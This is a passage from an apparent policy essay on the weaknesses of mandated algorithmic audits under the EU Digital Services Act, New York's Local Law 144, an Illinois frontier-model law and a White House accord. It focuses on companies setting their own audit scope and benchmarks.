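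The quality of an audit depends heavily on the obligation being audited. An auditor can fairly easily check whether an advertising archive exists, is searchable and is complete. But the DSA also requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks such as harm to users' mental health, and no accepted standard says when a video app has done enough. The Commission's auditing rules require platforms to give auditors the benchmarks the platforms use to judge their own compliance. An auditor with no better benchmark may end up confirming only that a platform met its own definition of "effective".

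Researchers expected such problems. In *Taming the Few* (2021), written while the DSA was still a proposal, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt warned that auditors could become captive to the few huge companies that choose and pay them. In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), Terzis, Veale and Gaumann predicted that traditional audit firms would take over the field. They worried that standard procedures, tight timetables and layers of subcontractors would weaken researchers' more ambitious methods for testing algorithms.

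The first reports matched the prediction about who would do the audits. They are weaker evidence about quality, because no independent team has repeated a large sample of these audits the way the engineers did in Gujarat.

The Commission's enforcement record does not show that the audits work either. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for failings that included its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. But the case came from the Commission's own investigation, which opened two years earlier and reached preliminary findings in July 2024, before X published its first audit.

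### When the company sets the scope

The DSA produced reports from companies that would probably have preferred not to publish them, while Local Law 144 produced 18 reports from 391 employers. The laws differ in many ways, including the size of the fines, but the most obvious reason for the different results is that the Commission decides who needs an audit under the DSA, while employers in New York decide for themselves.

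Illinois has mostly avoided New York's mistake. Its Act defines covered developers by revenue and training compute, which leave much less room for interpretation than "substantially assist". From January 2027, a large developer must also file a yearly disclosure statement with the state before it may develop or operate a frontier model there. Officials will have a list of developers a year before the audits begin, and can ask any company on it for a missing report. A developer might still understate its training compute, which outsiders have trouble checking.

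Illinois has done less about vague obligations, a problem that auditors face under the DSA. A frontier developer writes its own framework, chooses the auditor that checks it, and redacts the report. Together, these steps let a company get a clean report by promising little, though each is defensible alone. The developer knows its models best, somebody has to pay the auditor, and some details are dangerous to disclose.

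The same weakness is worse under the White House accord, since the companies also decide how much the auditor sees and whether anyone outside reads the result. The companies could fix part of this without a new law if they and their auditors published the questions and systems each audit will cover before it starts. If a company's riskiest internal model were missing from the list, customers and officials could object while there was still time to add it.
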